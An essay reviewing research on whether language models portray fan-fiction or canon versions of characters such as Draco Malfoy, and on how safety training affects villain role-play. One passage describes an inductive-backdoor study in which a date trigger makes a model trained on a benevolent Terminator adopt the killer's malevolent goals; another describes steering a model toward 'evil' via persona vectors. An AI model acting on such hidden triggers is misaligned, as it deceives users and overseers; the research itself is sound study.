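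A preference for formal text could favour encyclopaedia entries and reviews, many of which describe the canon Draco. It wouldn't obviously favour Rowling's novels over fan stories, since both are fiction. But the experiment used invented people and a short round of extra training, and its facts, such as birthplaces, had only one right answer. With Draco, a model can learn that the cruel version and the kind one belong to different kinds of story.

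Summaries and criticism may affect how a model plays a character more than their length suggests, because a model can learn a role from a description. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of this. An encyclopaedia entry that calls Draco a bully and a coward might affect a model's Draco in the same way, and counting only scenes from novels and fan stories would miss this effect. But fans also write essays and encyclopaedia entries about their own versions, so not all descriptions support canon.

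Post-training can change the weight on each version again. The polite Assistant described by the persona selection model may favour the gentler versions of Draco, or soften all of them. In the worked example, if post-training raised remorse in the canon version from 10% to 64%, a chatbot could reach 64% remorse with no weight on the fan version. We could not tell from that figure alone whether the remorse came from the fan version or from a softened canon version.

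### How a prompt's wording can call up a fan genre

Some prompts resemble fan fiction even before they describe the character's personality. Archive of Our Own puts a block of tags above each story, and Johnson and colleagues reproduce one from a *Star Wars* story. It includes "Hurt/Comfort", "Reconciliation" and "Canon-Typical Violence", followed by the story's dates, its length of 82,212 words and its 80 "kudos" (likes). Few documents other than fan stories begin like this. A user who types "Harry Potter/Draco Malfoy" and "Enemies to Lovers", both examples from Gupta and colleagues, therefore gives the model a strong clue about the genre.

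Requests can also follow the plot conventions of fan fiction. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) sorts fan fiction prompts by what they do to the original story:

- A continuation carries on after the original ends.
- An alternate universe keeps the characters but changes the world around them.
- A canon divergence changes one event and follows the consequences.
- A time-travel fix-it sends characters back to prevent something.
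- A crossover combines characters or settings from different works.

A user might write a canon divergence prompt asking what would have happened if Draco had refused the task Voldemort gives him in the sixth novel. This premise may appear in the model's training data mainly through fan stories. If so, the model could make Draco remorseful and kind, as those stories usually do, even though the user asked for neither trait.

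The Omegaverse test showed that fan vocabulary can evoke a fan genre, but not that it changes a known character. The vocabulary is also becoming less distinctive of fan writing. As Johnson and colleagues point out, commercial authors have adopted many tropes that fans created or popularized, so "enemies to lovers" may now suggest a published romance as readily as fan fiction.

Naming a source may have less effect than imitating it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) note that web pages about Apple's Tim Cook range from jokes to biographies, but ordinary pretraining treats them all alike. They trained a model with each page's web address above the text for the first 90% of training, and compared it with an ordinary model. Starting the output with Wikipedia's address made both models' text less toxic, with a larger effect in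 the model trained with addresses.

Gao and colleagues also invented a suitable web address for each of ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. This barely raised the ordinary model's average score, from 55.7 to 55.8, and raised the other model's from 56.7 to 57.2. So an ordinary model can react to the name of a source, but not reliably. An instruction such as "write this as if for Archive of Our Own" may have less effect than a few lines that read like a story from that site.

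A user who wants the canon version of a character can paste in a passage from the novels, and experiments on factual questions suggest that this should usually work. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Most of the models followed the document at least 95% of the time, however well known the fact was. The exception, a Llama model, followed it only 72% of the time when the fact was very well known. If the same holds for characters, a famous one like Draco may be harder to correct than an obscure one, at least in some models.

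Repetition inside a prompt can also influence a model. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting tables from a government registry and a social media user, and in some prompts the user's table appeared twice. The models tended to favour the repeated information. Instructing Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias but didn't remove it. A character description that mentions Draco's hidden kindness three times may therefore outweigh a single passage in which Rowling's Draco is cruel, although the study didn't test characters.

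### What fiction adds to a model

If fan stories can change a model's characters, fiction in general should visibly affect what a model predicts. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, tested this with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learns by guessing hidden words from the words on either side. They trained one copy on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels. The novels came from Smashwords, a site for self-published books, and were not fan fiction.

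On Wikipedia articles that neither copy had been trained on, the Wikipedia-only copy predicted 65% of hidden words correctly and the mixed copy 63%. The small loss is unsurprising, since the mixed copy was trained on a quarter less of Wikipedia. But it did better on some words, including "you", "she", "him", "want" and "could", and worse on some first names, such as Michelle and Ronnie. Roland and So conclude that novels helped the model keep track of a person through a text, because a pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced.

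The mixed copy did better on unseen novels, with 66% correct against 54%. Roland and So put the gain at about one bit per word, which is like halving the number of words the model is choosing between. They also picked out the passages where training on novels had helped most, one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character in it, talking, thinking or touching.

The two copies also wrote differently. Roland and So had each copy generate fifty sentences by repeatedly hiding and replacing words. The Wikipedia-only copy produced sentences about elections, birds' nests and record charts. About half of the mixed copy's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

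So a modest amount of fiction can change how a model writes about people. The study did not test whether fiction changes a particular character, and because it used only one copy of each kind, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. BERT is also much smaller than current chatbots and had no post-training.

### How a role changes an answer

In the next step, a cue about who is speaking changes what the model says. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traced this inside Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers told the model it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups. It gave the correct answer when it had no role or was told it was a graduate student.

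The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a map of which parts of the model's internal activity contributed to the reply. The words "preschool student" activated a representation of young children, although the prompt hadn't mentioned age. This activated a representation of speaking as a child, which strengthened the one for "I don't know". When the researchers artificially strengthened one of the child representations and asked the model how old it was, it said it was five. Without this change, it replied that it was an AI made by Anthropic.

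The answer depended on the question's difficulty as well as the role. When playing a preschooler, the model could still give the square root of 25, which few real preschoolers could do, so the role had not removed the model's knowledge.

Anthropic calls this result preliminary, and the graph covers only one prompt. A preschooler is a type of person, not a named character with competing versions, so the study doesn't show how a model chooses between two versions of Draco.

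### One character, two films

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) comes closer to testing which version of a character a model will play. In the film *The Terminator*, a machine arrives in 1984 to kill a woman named Sarah Connor. In *Terminator 2*, a machine of the same type protects her son. The researchers trained a model on the protector's benevolent goals. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's malevolent goals.

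The training examples covered only the good Terminator. The model must have already learned about the bad one, presumably in pretraining, and the date in the prompt was enough to bring him out. This is the best evidence here that a small detail in a prompt can decide which version of a character a model plays. It also shows that a model can retain a version it is not playing, even after training that favours another.

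Both Terminators are canon, however, and the date distinguishes them. The two Dracos are harder to tell apart because they attend the same school in the same years and have the same friends and enemies. A prompt that mentions Hogwarts and Harry fits either Draco, so the model would have to rely more on its starting weights or on stylistic clues.

### The missing experiment

The Omegaverse test supports only the first part of the mechanism for fan text, which is that a model can learn a fan genre and the genre's vocabulary can elicit it. None of these experiments measured how much weight a model gives to a fan version when given only a character's name, or how much a passage of canon reduces that weight. The evidence that context selects between versions comes from films and invented personas.

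Roland and So's design could fill part of this gap. A researcher could train two models that differed only in whether their data included fan stories, ask both to write Draco from his name alone, and compare the results with the novels. The researcher would have to keep the total amount of text the same and choose carefully what replaced the fan stories, because a model trained on published romances instead might also write a seductive Draco. Without such a pair of models, researchers have to work with finished chatbots, in which the effects of fan stories, films, reviews and post-training are already mixed together.

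## Do models play the fan version when tested?

No published study appears to have scored a model's portrayal of a character against both canon and fan writing, so nobody knows whether a chatbot will play Rowling's version or the fans' when told only to play Draco Malfoy. Existing role-play tests measure narrower things, such as whether a model can keep two official versions of a hero apart, and whether its background knowledge can override the role a user gives it. Their results suggest that a fan version could affect a portrayal, but many of the tests relied on references and judges that might not have detected it.

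### The closest existing test

*Beyond One World* (Ngokpol, Kerdthaisong et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell versions of the same superhero apart. Its questions cover 90 versions of 30 Marvel and DC heroes, including the Spider-Men of three film series. Each prompt named the hero and the source, and the model answered multiple-choice questions with four options about events in that version's life. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, with 70% correct.

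The researchers then asked models playing one version of a hero the questions meant for the other versions. All seven models did worse. Sonnet 3.5's score fell to 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 66% to 42%. Ngokpol and colleagues conclude that models confuse the versions. That may be right, but a model that faithfully played one Spider-Man would not know what had happened to another, and the paper doesn't explain which answer counted as correct in that case.

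A bigger limitation for studying fan writing is that all 90 versions are official and every prompt specified one of them. The results therefore cannot show which version a model plays when the user gives only a character's name.

### Answering from the wrong knowledge

A user who wants the canon Draco can describe him in the prompt, but a model that has also learned the fans' version might still draw on it. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar failure, in which a model playing one character answers using knowledge that the character should not have.

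The researchers chose 40 real and fictional characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The models played only the 20 "historical" characters, a loose label that covers Shakespeare and Confucius but also the film boxer Rocky Balboa. The 20 contemporary characters served as people the historical ones could not know.

The researchers asked, for instance, whether Shakespeare knew Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. The right answer was no. In a separate conversation, they asked the model, still playing Shakespeare, who taught her to play chess. One of the five options gave the true answer, but the right choice for Shakespeare was "I cannot answer that question". Other questions concerned modern things such as smartphones.

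| Model | Correctly denied knowledge | Correctly declined to answer | Denied knowledge but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 38% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88% | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 60% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 denied knowledge but answered anyway in 88% of the questions about specific people, compared with 5% of those about modern objects.

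To check whether the answers came from memory, Han and colleagues asked the model the same questions while it played the other person, in this case Beth Harmon. They looked at cases where the model had denied knowing someone and then picked the true answer about them. When playing that person, GPT-5.5 also answered correctly in 510 of 519 such cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all 388. The researchers call this parametric override, meaning that the model answers from its stored knowledge instead of following the role.

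Override explains much less of GPT-4o's behaviour. In about 570 cases, GPT-4o denied knowing the person but answered anyway. It usually chose a false answer, and chose the true one in only 60 of those cases. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it included instructions both to "select the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say, which conflict for Shakespeare.

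It helped to have GPT-4o first say, in the same conversation, whether it knew the person. It then declined to answer 81% of the time, up from 10%. Han and colleagues warn that it may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "no".

Models failed around half or more of the questions for English-language and Spanish characters, but under 40% for Korean and Indonesian ones. Han and colleagues suggest that models have more difficulty suppressing knowledge about well-documented characters. If so, Draco would be a hard case. But the regional gaps varied a lot between models, and the researchers acknowledge that their test cannot show where a model's knowledge came from.

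CHARM suggests that a model's description of a character is poor evidence of how it will play him. A chatbot could correctly explain that Rowling's Draco is a bully and then write him as remorseful. CHARM doesn't show that this happens, since it tested facts about other people, not competing versions of one character.

### Leaks without a famous character

A model can break character in this way even when nobody famous is involved. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) put information in the prompt that the character shouldn't know. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays a character who overhears them but speaks no Spanish, and a companion asks the character what the mechanics said.

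Each scene had a twin in which a different object was hidden in a different place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang took the percentage of replies that mentioned the scene's secret and subtracted the percentage that mentioned the twin's. Across 11 open-weight models, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character could not understand the speech and 72 when the character could not hear it. In a second set of scenes, with invented characters from invented communities, the difference averaged 61 points.

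Leading proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never leaked by more than 1 point in the main test, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5, at up to 36 points, leaked often. But low leakage could depend on trivial details of the prompt. Rearranging the scene information, without changing what the character could hear, raised leakage from 0 to 62 points in Gemma-4-31B, an open model. Four such changes together raised it from 0 to 21 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that used only one prompt layout could therefore miss fan influence.

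Zhang could stop the leaks by giving the model only what the character had perceived. That remedy isn't available for fan writing, because the model absorbed it in training. A user who types "play Draco Malfoy" also doesn't say which version of Draco to play, so a model that plays the fans' Draco isn't overriding any limit the user set.

### Famous characters and invented ones

If models rely heavily on what they have read about a character, they should play famous characters differently from ones they have never encountered. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 known characters from 34 films, series and games with 102 invented ones. Every character had a profile of about 600 words covering the same 28 points, such as goals, dislikes and behaviour in conflicts. Claude wrote the known characters' profiles from fan-edited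 web pages and the invented characters' profiles from stories generated by another model.

Five models played the characters in two tests. In PersonaGym, the models answered single interview questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. In CoSER, three characters acted out a scene over 18 turns, which GPT-4o also scored. Higher scores are better in both tests.

| Model | PersonaGym, known | PersonaGym, invented | CoSER, known | CoSER, invented |
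|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.50 | 4.43 | 20.7 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.66 | 4.62 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Mistral Small | 4.58 | 4.53 | 31.3 | 33.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.68 | 4.68 | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.53 | 4.54 | 38.1 | 42.6 |

A character's fame made little difference to the models' scores. The gaps in PersonaGym were tiny. In CoSER, every model scored higher with invented characters, but only DeepSeek's gap was statistically significant. The gap between moral and immoral characters was much larger, and safety training may be part of the reason.

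Jun and colleagues also swapped the names, ages, origins and looks of known and invented characters while keeping the personalities the same. If a famous name strongly evoked its own personality, it should have pulled the portrayal away from the profile and lowered the score. PersonaGym scores fell by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but they fell about as much when a famous personality got an invented character's name as when an invented personality got a famous name, so the mismatch seems to have mattered more than the fame.

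These results suggest that a detailed canon profile would largely keep a fan version out. They provide little evidence about short prompts, and Jun and colleagues limit the finding to rich profiles. Profiles may also work less well in longer scenes, since scores for known characters fell as scenes got longer, while scores for invented characters held up or improved. The researchers think memories of a known character compete with the supplied profile. Those memories could include fan writing, but they could also include episodes that the profile left out.

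Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, removed only the character's name from each profile. On a Chinese test with 77 characters, GPT-4o's score for character consistency fell from 2.88 to 2.79 out of 5. The scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B barely changed. The method probably understates the effect of a name, because a profile of Harry Potter without his name still mentioned his friends Ron and Hermione.

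GPT-4o scored slightly higher with the characters' names than without them. If the names had evoked fan versions at odds with the reference, removing them should have raised the score. But Peng and Chen put the names back before scoring, so the scoring model may have used what it had learned about each character.

### What counts as the right answer

Researchers take their references for character fidelity from very different places.

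*Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing* (2025) introduced the Fandom Benchmark, which covers 83 characters and 5,141 scenes and uses Fandom, a site that hosts fan-edited encyclopaedias. The model being tested receives a character's profile and a scene, and predicts what the character does next. A second model compares the prediction with what the character actually did. It gives 100 points if the real action implies the prediction, 0 if the two contradict each other, and 50 otherwise. *Codified Finite-State Machines for Role-Playing* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark to test a way of tracking a character's changing state of mind.

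If a model plays a softened version of a character, the middle score could hide it. In Rowling's sixth novel, Draco catches Harry spying on him and breaks Harry's nose. If a test used that scene, a reply in which Draco only sneers might count as neutral and get half marks.

Editors of Fandom pages are trying to describe canon, so a reference taken from these pages isn't necessarily a fan version. For example, Ngokpol and colleagues took the age of the superhero Thor, about 1,500 years, from a Fandom page that relied on a line in *Avengers: Infinity War*. A fan fiction writer would have been free to invent an age. The editors can still make mistakes or dwell on their favourites.

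Fanon is more likely to enter these tests through personality votes. Users of a site called the Personality Database vote on a character's psychological type. Ngokpol and colleagues gave the results to their judge as facts about each hero, and Peng and Chen used them as "human-annotated" data. A voter who mostly reads fan fiction could easily vote based on the fan version.

The safest reference for canon is the original text. *Large Language Models Meet Harry Potter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collects all the dialogue in Rowling's series and labels the speakers, scenes and relationships. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restarts stories partway through and keeps the author's continuation as a reference. But a model may have memorised a famous book. It could then reproduce Draco's next line perfectly and still play him differently in a scene Rowling never wrote.

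Some researchers have a model write the reference answers. *ArcANE* (2026), which tests whether a model's portrayal of a character fits a particular point in the story, acknowledges that its account of a character is "not the only defensible reading". The same model pipeline produced both the reference answers and the character descriptions that helped the tested models most. If that pipeline had absorbed a fan version of a character, both would contain the same error, and a tested model that repeated it would appear faithful to the original.

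Jun and colleagues' profiles have a milder form of this risk. The researchers told Claude to align the details of well-known characters with "established canon", which encouraged it to add details from memory. When they checked the profiles, about 12 of the 153 statements in an average profile had no clear support in the source text.

Other projects use looser standards than strict canon. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024) aims to match "user perceptions of fictional characters". The guidelines in *FURINA* (2025) tell a model to draw on its pretrained knowledge and on "commonly accepted" facts about a setting. By either standard, a fan trait that most users believe would count as correct. The scores therefore can't be used to detect fan influence, though these standards may suit a company selling chatbots to fans.

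### When the judge has read the same stories

When one model rates how faithful another model's scene is to a character, the score may hide errors that both models learned from the same fan archives. For example, if a chatbot writes a scene in which Draco Malfoy comforts a crying first-year, the judging model may compare it with the fans' Draco and give it nine out of ten.

A written canon profile gives the judge something besides its memory to check against, and some evidence suggests that judges use it. When Jun and colleagues made a model express the villainous parts of its profiles more strongly, GPT-4o's fidelity scores for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4. A judge biased toward nice characters would have lowered them. But a profile can't cover everything, so if it doesn't mention how Draco treats younger pupils, the judge has to rely on memory.

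Judges may also favour answers like their own. In *Beyond One World*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the moral dilemmas, took the test and judged the results. It gave itself the highest marks of the seven models for both action and reasoning on the dilemmas, although it picked the correct option only 57% of the time, the third-lowest rate.

Before relying on a model as a judge, researchers could give it plain summaries of scenes from the novels and from fan stories, without saying which was which, and see whether it rated Rowling's Draco as more faithful. Summaries would work better than extracts, because the model might recognise Rowling's sentences. Human judges need a similar check, because fans sometimes mistake fanon for canon. People scoring a portrayal should therefore work from a written list of traits.

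### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would start with traits that measurably differ between canon and fan stories. To find them, researchers would have to count how often each trait appears in comparable scenes from the novels and the fan stories. Kang's rankings of Draco can't be used directly, because they compare fan stories with a forum.

The test should include fan traits that the Assistant's politeness wouldn't produce, such as leather trousers or the ruthlessness of the more murderous fan versions of Draco. It should leave out any trait that appears in the films.

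Each fan trait would need a decoy, an equally plausible detail that neither Rowling nor her fans favour. If the trait is leather trousers, the decoy might be a velvet waistcoat. Researchers could then subtract the decoy's frequency from the fan trait's, as Zhang did with the twin scenes, to see whether the model had learned the trait or was just adding plausible details.

The model would then continue a new scene from a short, neutral opening, such as Draco finding a younger pupil alone in a corridor. A base model needs an opening like this because a bare name could just as well begin an encyclopaedia entry. The researchers would use three versions of the prompt, each in several layouts:

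- the opening alone
- the opening after a few passages from the novels
- the opening under a fan-archive header that gives the word count, chapters and kudos.

The header can't contain tags that describe the character, because the model might then just be following instructions, as happened in the *Persona 4* chat that Gupta and colleagues examined.

Researchers should give the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. OLMo would be a good choice because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training text and versions of the model from different stages of training. Researchers could search that text and count the fan stories, copies of the novels and other pages about each character. For comparison, they would need similar characters without a fandom, such as school bullies from novels that few fans write about, and some characters invented for the test.

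About 200 replies per condition would usually be enough to detect a trait rising from 10% to 20% of replies. Researchers would need to test dozens of characters to draw conclusions about characters in general, because even a thousand replies about Draco wouldn't show whether the result holds for others.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| With the opening alone, fan traits beat their decoys, even in the base model | The model plays the fan version by default |
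| The effect is larger for characters with a larger share of fan text in training | Fan writing is the likely cause |
| Fan traits appear only under the fan-archive header | The model knows the fan version but doesn't play it by default |
| Characters become kinder whether or not they have a fandom, and other fan traits are missing | Something other than fan writing softens them |
| The change appears only after post-training | Post-training is the likelier cause, though it may have brought out a fan version that the base model already knew |
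| Traits appear about as often as in the novels, in every layout of the opening alone | Evidence against fan influence |

If the model is choosing between versions, giving it passages from the novels should also reduce the fan traits. If the traits don't decrease, either the fan version is unusually strong or the model isn't using the passages much. Asking the model a question about the passages would help distinguish these explanations.

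The second result in the table would be the most persuasive, but popular characters also attract films, reviews and published imitations, so researchers would have to compare characters with similar amounts of other text. Even then, the result would be a correlation. Showing directly that fan stories caused the change would require training two models, one with the stories and one without.

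## Could safety training explain the changes instead?

A kind Draco Malfoy is weak evidence of fan influence, because developers train chatbots to be kind. If a chatbot's Draco comforts a crying first-year, where Rowling's would probably have laughed, the kindness may come from fan stories or from the Assistant's considerate manner.

Safety training and fan stories should have different effects across characters and models, although one scene isn't enough to tell them apart. Safety training, the part of post-training that discourages harmful replies, should soften every villain, including those with no fans. Base models haven't had this training, so they should soften villains less. Fan stories should instead change each character in the way its fans prefer, and some fans make a character darker, more romantic or more competent.

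### How well chatbots play villains

In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues compared how faithfully language models play heroes and villains. They took 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the levels and described each character with traits from a list of 77. The 18 models they tested included versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. In each prompt, they told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene.

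A judging model then listed everything in the performance that contradicted the profile and rated each mistake's severity from 1 to 5. The score starts at 5 and loses half the mistakes' total severity, plus a tenth of the worst mistake's severity. It gains 0.15 for each turn the character speaks, since longer scenes give more chances for mistakes. A character who speaks four times and makes two mistakes, of severity 3 and 1, gets 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

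| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragon, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoist, who puts self-interest first without necessarily being malicious | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villain, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Scores fell at every level from paragons to villains, but most of the drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, so models seem to have trouble with selfishness as well as cruelty. Neither the prompt's narrative perspective nor letting a model reason before answering made much difference. The total drop was 0.59 points, roughly the deduction for one extra minor mistake per character.

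Characters with negative traits lost an average of 3.41 points, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. The largest penalties that Yi and colleagues highlight among villains were for hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) characters. They think these traits are hard for models to portray because safety training teaches models to be honest and helpful. Their figures fit this explanation only loosely. Loyal villains lost 3.74 points and even loyal paragons lost 3.43, while cruel villains lost 3.33. Since each character has several traits, a trait's average penalty may depend heavily on the other traits that appear with it.

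The mistakes sometimes made characters cruder instead of kinder. In one scene, the fantasy villains Maeve and Erawan, both schemers, meet outside his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve shout insults and Erawan shove and grab, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. A model that played Draco the way Claude Opus 4.1 played these villains would turn his sly taunts into crude threats. That would be unfaithful to the character, but it wouldn't resemble the gentle fan version.

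Yi and colleagues also point to the ranking of models as evidence for safety training. GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, with 2.96, while Claude Opus 4.1, from a family known for strong safety training, came sixteenth with 2.48. But they did not measure how much safety training each model had received, and the two models ranked below Claude were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max. Yi and colleagues also tested no base models and did not compare villains with large fandoms to villains with none.

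### Villains without fans

Nearly half of the 211 characters in the experiments by Jun and colleagues were newly invented, so they had no fan-written versions. Immoral characters scored lower than moral ones in all five models. That result combines known and invented characters, so it doesn't rule out fan influence, but a second experiment comes closer to doing so.

Jun and colleagues had a model rewrite the profiles of good characters to make them immoral, without changing their names, ages or looks. Qwen3-235B's average score in acted scenes fell from 38.1 to 15.9. The reverse rewrite, from immoral to moral, raised it from 29.7 to 33.1. Changing only a good character's goal to an immoral one lowered the score to 26.0. The clash between the new goal and the rest of the profile may explain part of that fall, but giving an immoral character a good goal also created a clash, and the score stayed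 at about 30. Any fan tradition attached to a character's name was the same before and after the rewrite, so it probably didn't cause these changes.

Ordinary roles show a similar pattern. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models about 8,000 roles, such as a trade compliance officer who must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. In each dilemma, one option served the role's values and the other ethical norms. Only five models chose the role's values more than half the time. GPT-4.1 did so in 59% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13%.

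This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o wrote the roles' values to oppose the ethical ones. A real compliance officer might well report the problem, so a model that chose to report it hasn't clearly broken character. *Breaking the Assistant Mold* (2026) avoids the forced choice by looking at characters that other systems had generated from scratch. It reports that these characters overwhelmingly agreed with moral statements and answered whatever anyone asked them. No fan had written about them either, so a model evidently doesn't need fan stories to make a character agreeable.

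### Cautious characters in unfamiliar stories

Zhang and colleagues built a simulation called ANIMASK to find out what the model itself adds to a character. It stops a story partway through and has language models act out the rest. They used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the models could recognise or continue them, so fan writing about these characters can't explain the results.

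The simulation stopped each story between 50% and 70% of the way through. It built every main character's persona from the text up to that point and withheld the author's ending for comparison. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then played out all 40 stories. The characters acted on their own motives, and no one directed the plot.

The replays had flatter endings than the originals. The originals settled their central conflict in 39 of 40 cases, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. In one original script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses it. The replays were also gloomier and their relationships cooler, mainly because many of the scripts had happy endings that the replays never reached. For Draco, this would suggest a stalemate with Harry, whereas fan stories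 often bring the two together.

For 3,846 decisions, Zhang and colleagues also had the model choose again with the character's persona removed and only the name, location and factual memories kept. A judging model placed each choice on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line through force, threats, theft or deception. It also judged which step fit the persona.

About three-quarters of the time, the model without the persona made a choice that the persona would accept. When it didn't, its choice was more often too cautious for the persona than too forceful. One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She fully affirmed this in every interview during the story, then backed down from a forceful act that her persona called for. The model also backed down without the persona.

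However, these results suggest that Draco would usually hex someone if his persona called for it. Characters crossed a line 80% of the time when their personas called for it. Without the persona, the model did so 66% of the time, though that figure may be too high because the persona had already shaped the story up to that moment.

The other 20% of those choices had to be milder, since crossing a line is the top step of the scale. Characters who should have yielded pushed harder 33% of the time. So the models may pull characters towards the middle of the scale as well as towards caution. Rowling's Draco is both a bully and a coward, so such a pull could make him less vicious and braver. Fan stories that cast him as a repentant spy change him in much the same way, so even a braver Draco would not show whether the pull or the fan stories caused the change.

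The flat endings may have other causes. Language models also ran the world around the characters and decided when a story had stalled, and Zhang and colleagues did not test replacements for those models. A second human writer might also have departed from the author's ending. All six models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether their caution came from that stage or from pretraining.

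### When different personas become alike

Safety training might also make characters resemble one another. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics, occupation and hobbies. The models answered a 44-question personality test and 131 moral questions in character, and introduced themselves in their own words.

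Xiao and colleagues compared the simulated personas' personality answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They drew a boundary around each person's answers, based on the distance to similar people, and checked whether any persona fell inside. Depending on the model, between 6% and 80% of the boundaries contained a persona, and adding more personas barely raised that share. On the moral questions, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers, and one small model gave all its personas the same answer to 17 of the 131 questions.

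But personas can become more alike without becoming milder. The models that most closely followed their assigned personality levels also exaggerated the differences between high and low levels of a trait. In Qwen3-32B, the average gap was 13.7 standard deviations, whereas differences between groups of people are usually 0.5 or less. A model that treats "disagreeable" as an extreme could play Draco as a caricature of a bully, much like the shouting villains that Yi and colleagues found. This Draco would be more like other chatbot bullies than like the Draco of any particular fan community.

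The sameness is not clearly due to safety training either. After further training on role-play, Llama-3.1-8B reached 16% of human neighbourhoods, down from 47%, and gave the neutral answer to 84% of the personality questions. Xiao and colleagues did not test base models, which often fail to follow a persona instruction, and they do not claim to know how much of the problem comes from post-training.

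### Before and after safety training

The best evidence for the safety-training explanation comes from Jun and colleagues, who compared versions of OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its training. Its developer first trained it to imitate sample replies, then to favour the better of two replies (preference training), and finally to solve tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

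| Version | Fidelity, moral characters | Fidelity, immoral characters |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating sample replies | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After preference training | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 15.2 | 7.6 |

Preference training roughly halved fidelity to immoral characters and slightly raised it for moral ones. All three versions share the same pretraining, so differences in exposure to fan stories can't explain the drop. Jun and colleagues caution that safety training may not account for the whole gap in fidelity between heroes and villains, because conflict and manipulation may be harder to write.

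The first version in the table isn't a base model, because it had already been through some post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked earlier in training, using a smaller OLMo model. They had it write about a character named Alex who means to cause harm, then about a harmless one, and took the difference in internal activity as a direction for "evil". They found a usable direction after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding this direction to the finished chatbot still made its answers more evil, but the effect shrank sharply at preference training, the same stage at which Jun and colleagues saw fidelity to immoral characters fall.

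Together, the two studies make it likely that a model learns to play villains in pretraining and that preference training restrains it from doing so. Neither shows how a base model plays a well-known villain. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, but the way ordinary people behave is a poor guide to how Draco would behave.

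### Where the two explanations disagree

| Case | Safety training predicts | Fan influence predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villains with no fandom | Softer portrayals | No change | Some support for safety training, though most tests measured fidelity or caution, not kindness |
| Base models | Less softening | Fan traits already present | Indirect support for safety training, but no test of a named villain |
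| Characters whose fans make them darker | Softer, or no change | Darker than canon | Untested |
| Characters whose fans make them more romantic or competent | No change specific to that character | The same change that fans make | Untested |

Existing data support safety training as a reason models portray villains poorly, but they hardly test the influence of fan writing. The fact that models mishandle invented villains doesn't rule out an effect of fan stories on how they portray famous ones.

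Characters whose fans make them darker would provide the clearest test. Suppose most fan writers turn a kindly headmaster into a schemer. Safety training would tend to keep him kind, so if a model given only his name portrayed him as a schemer, that would be hard to explain without fan writing, unless the films and reviews had also made him one. Draco is less suitable because his fans have written both gentle and murderous versions of him.

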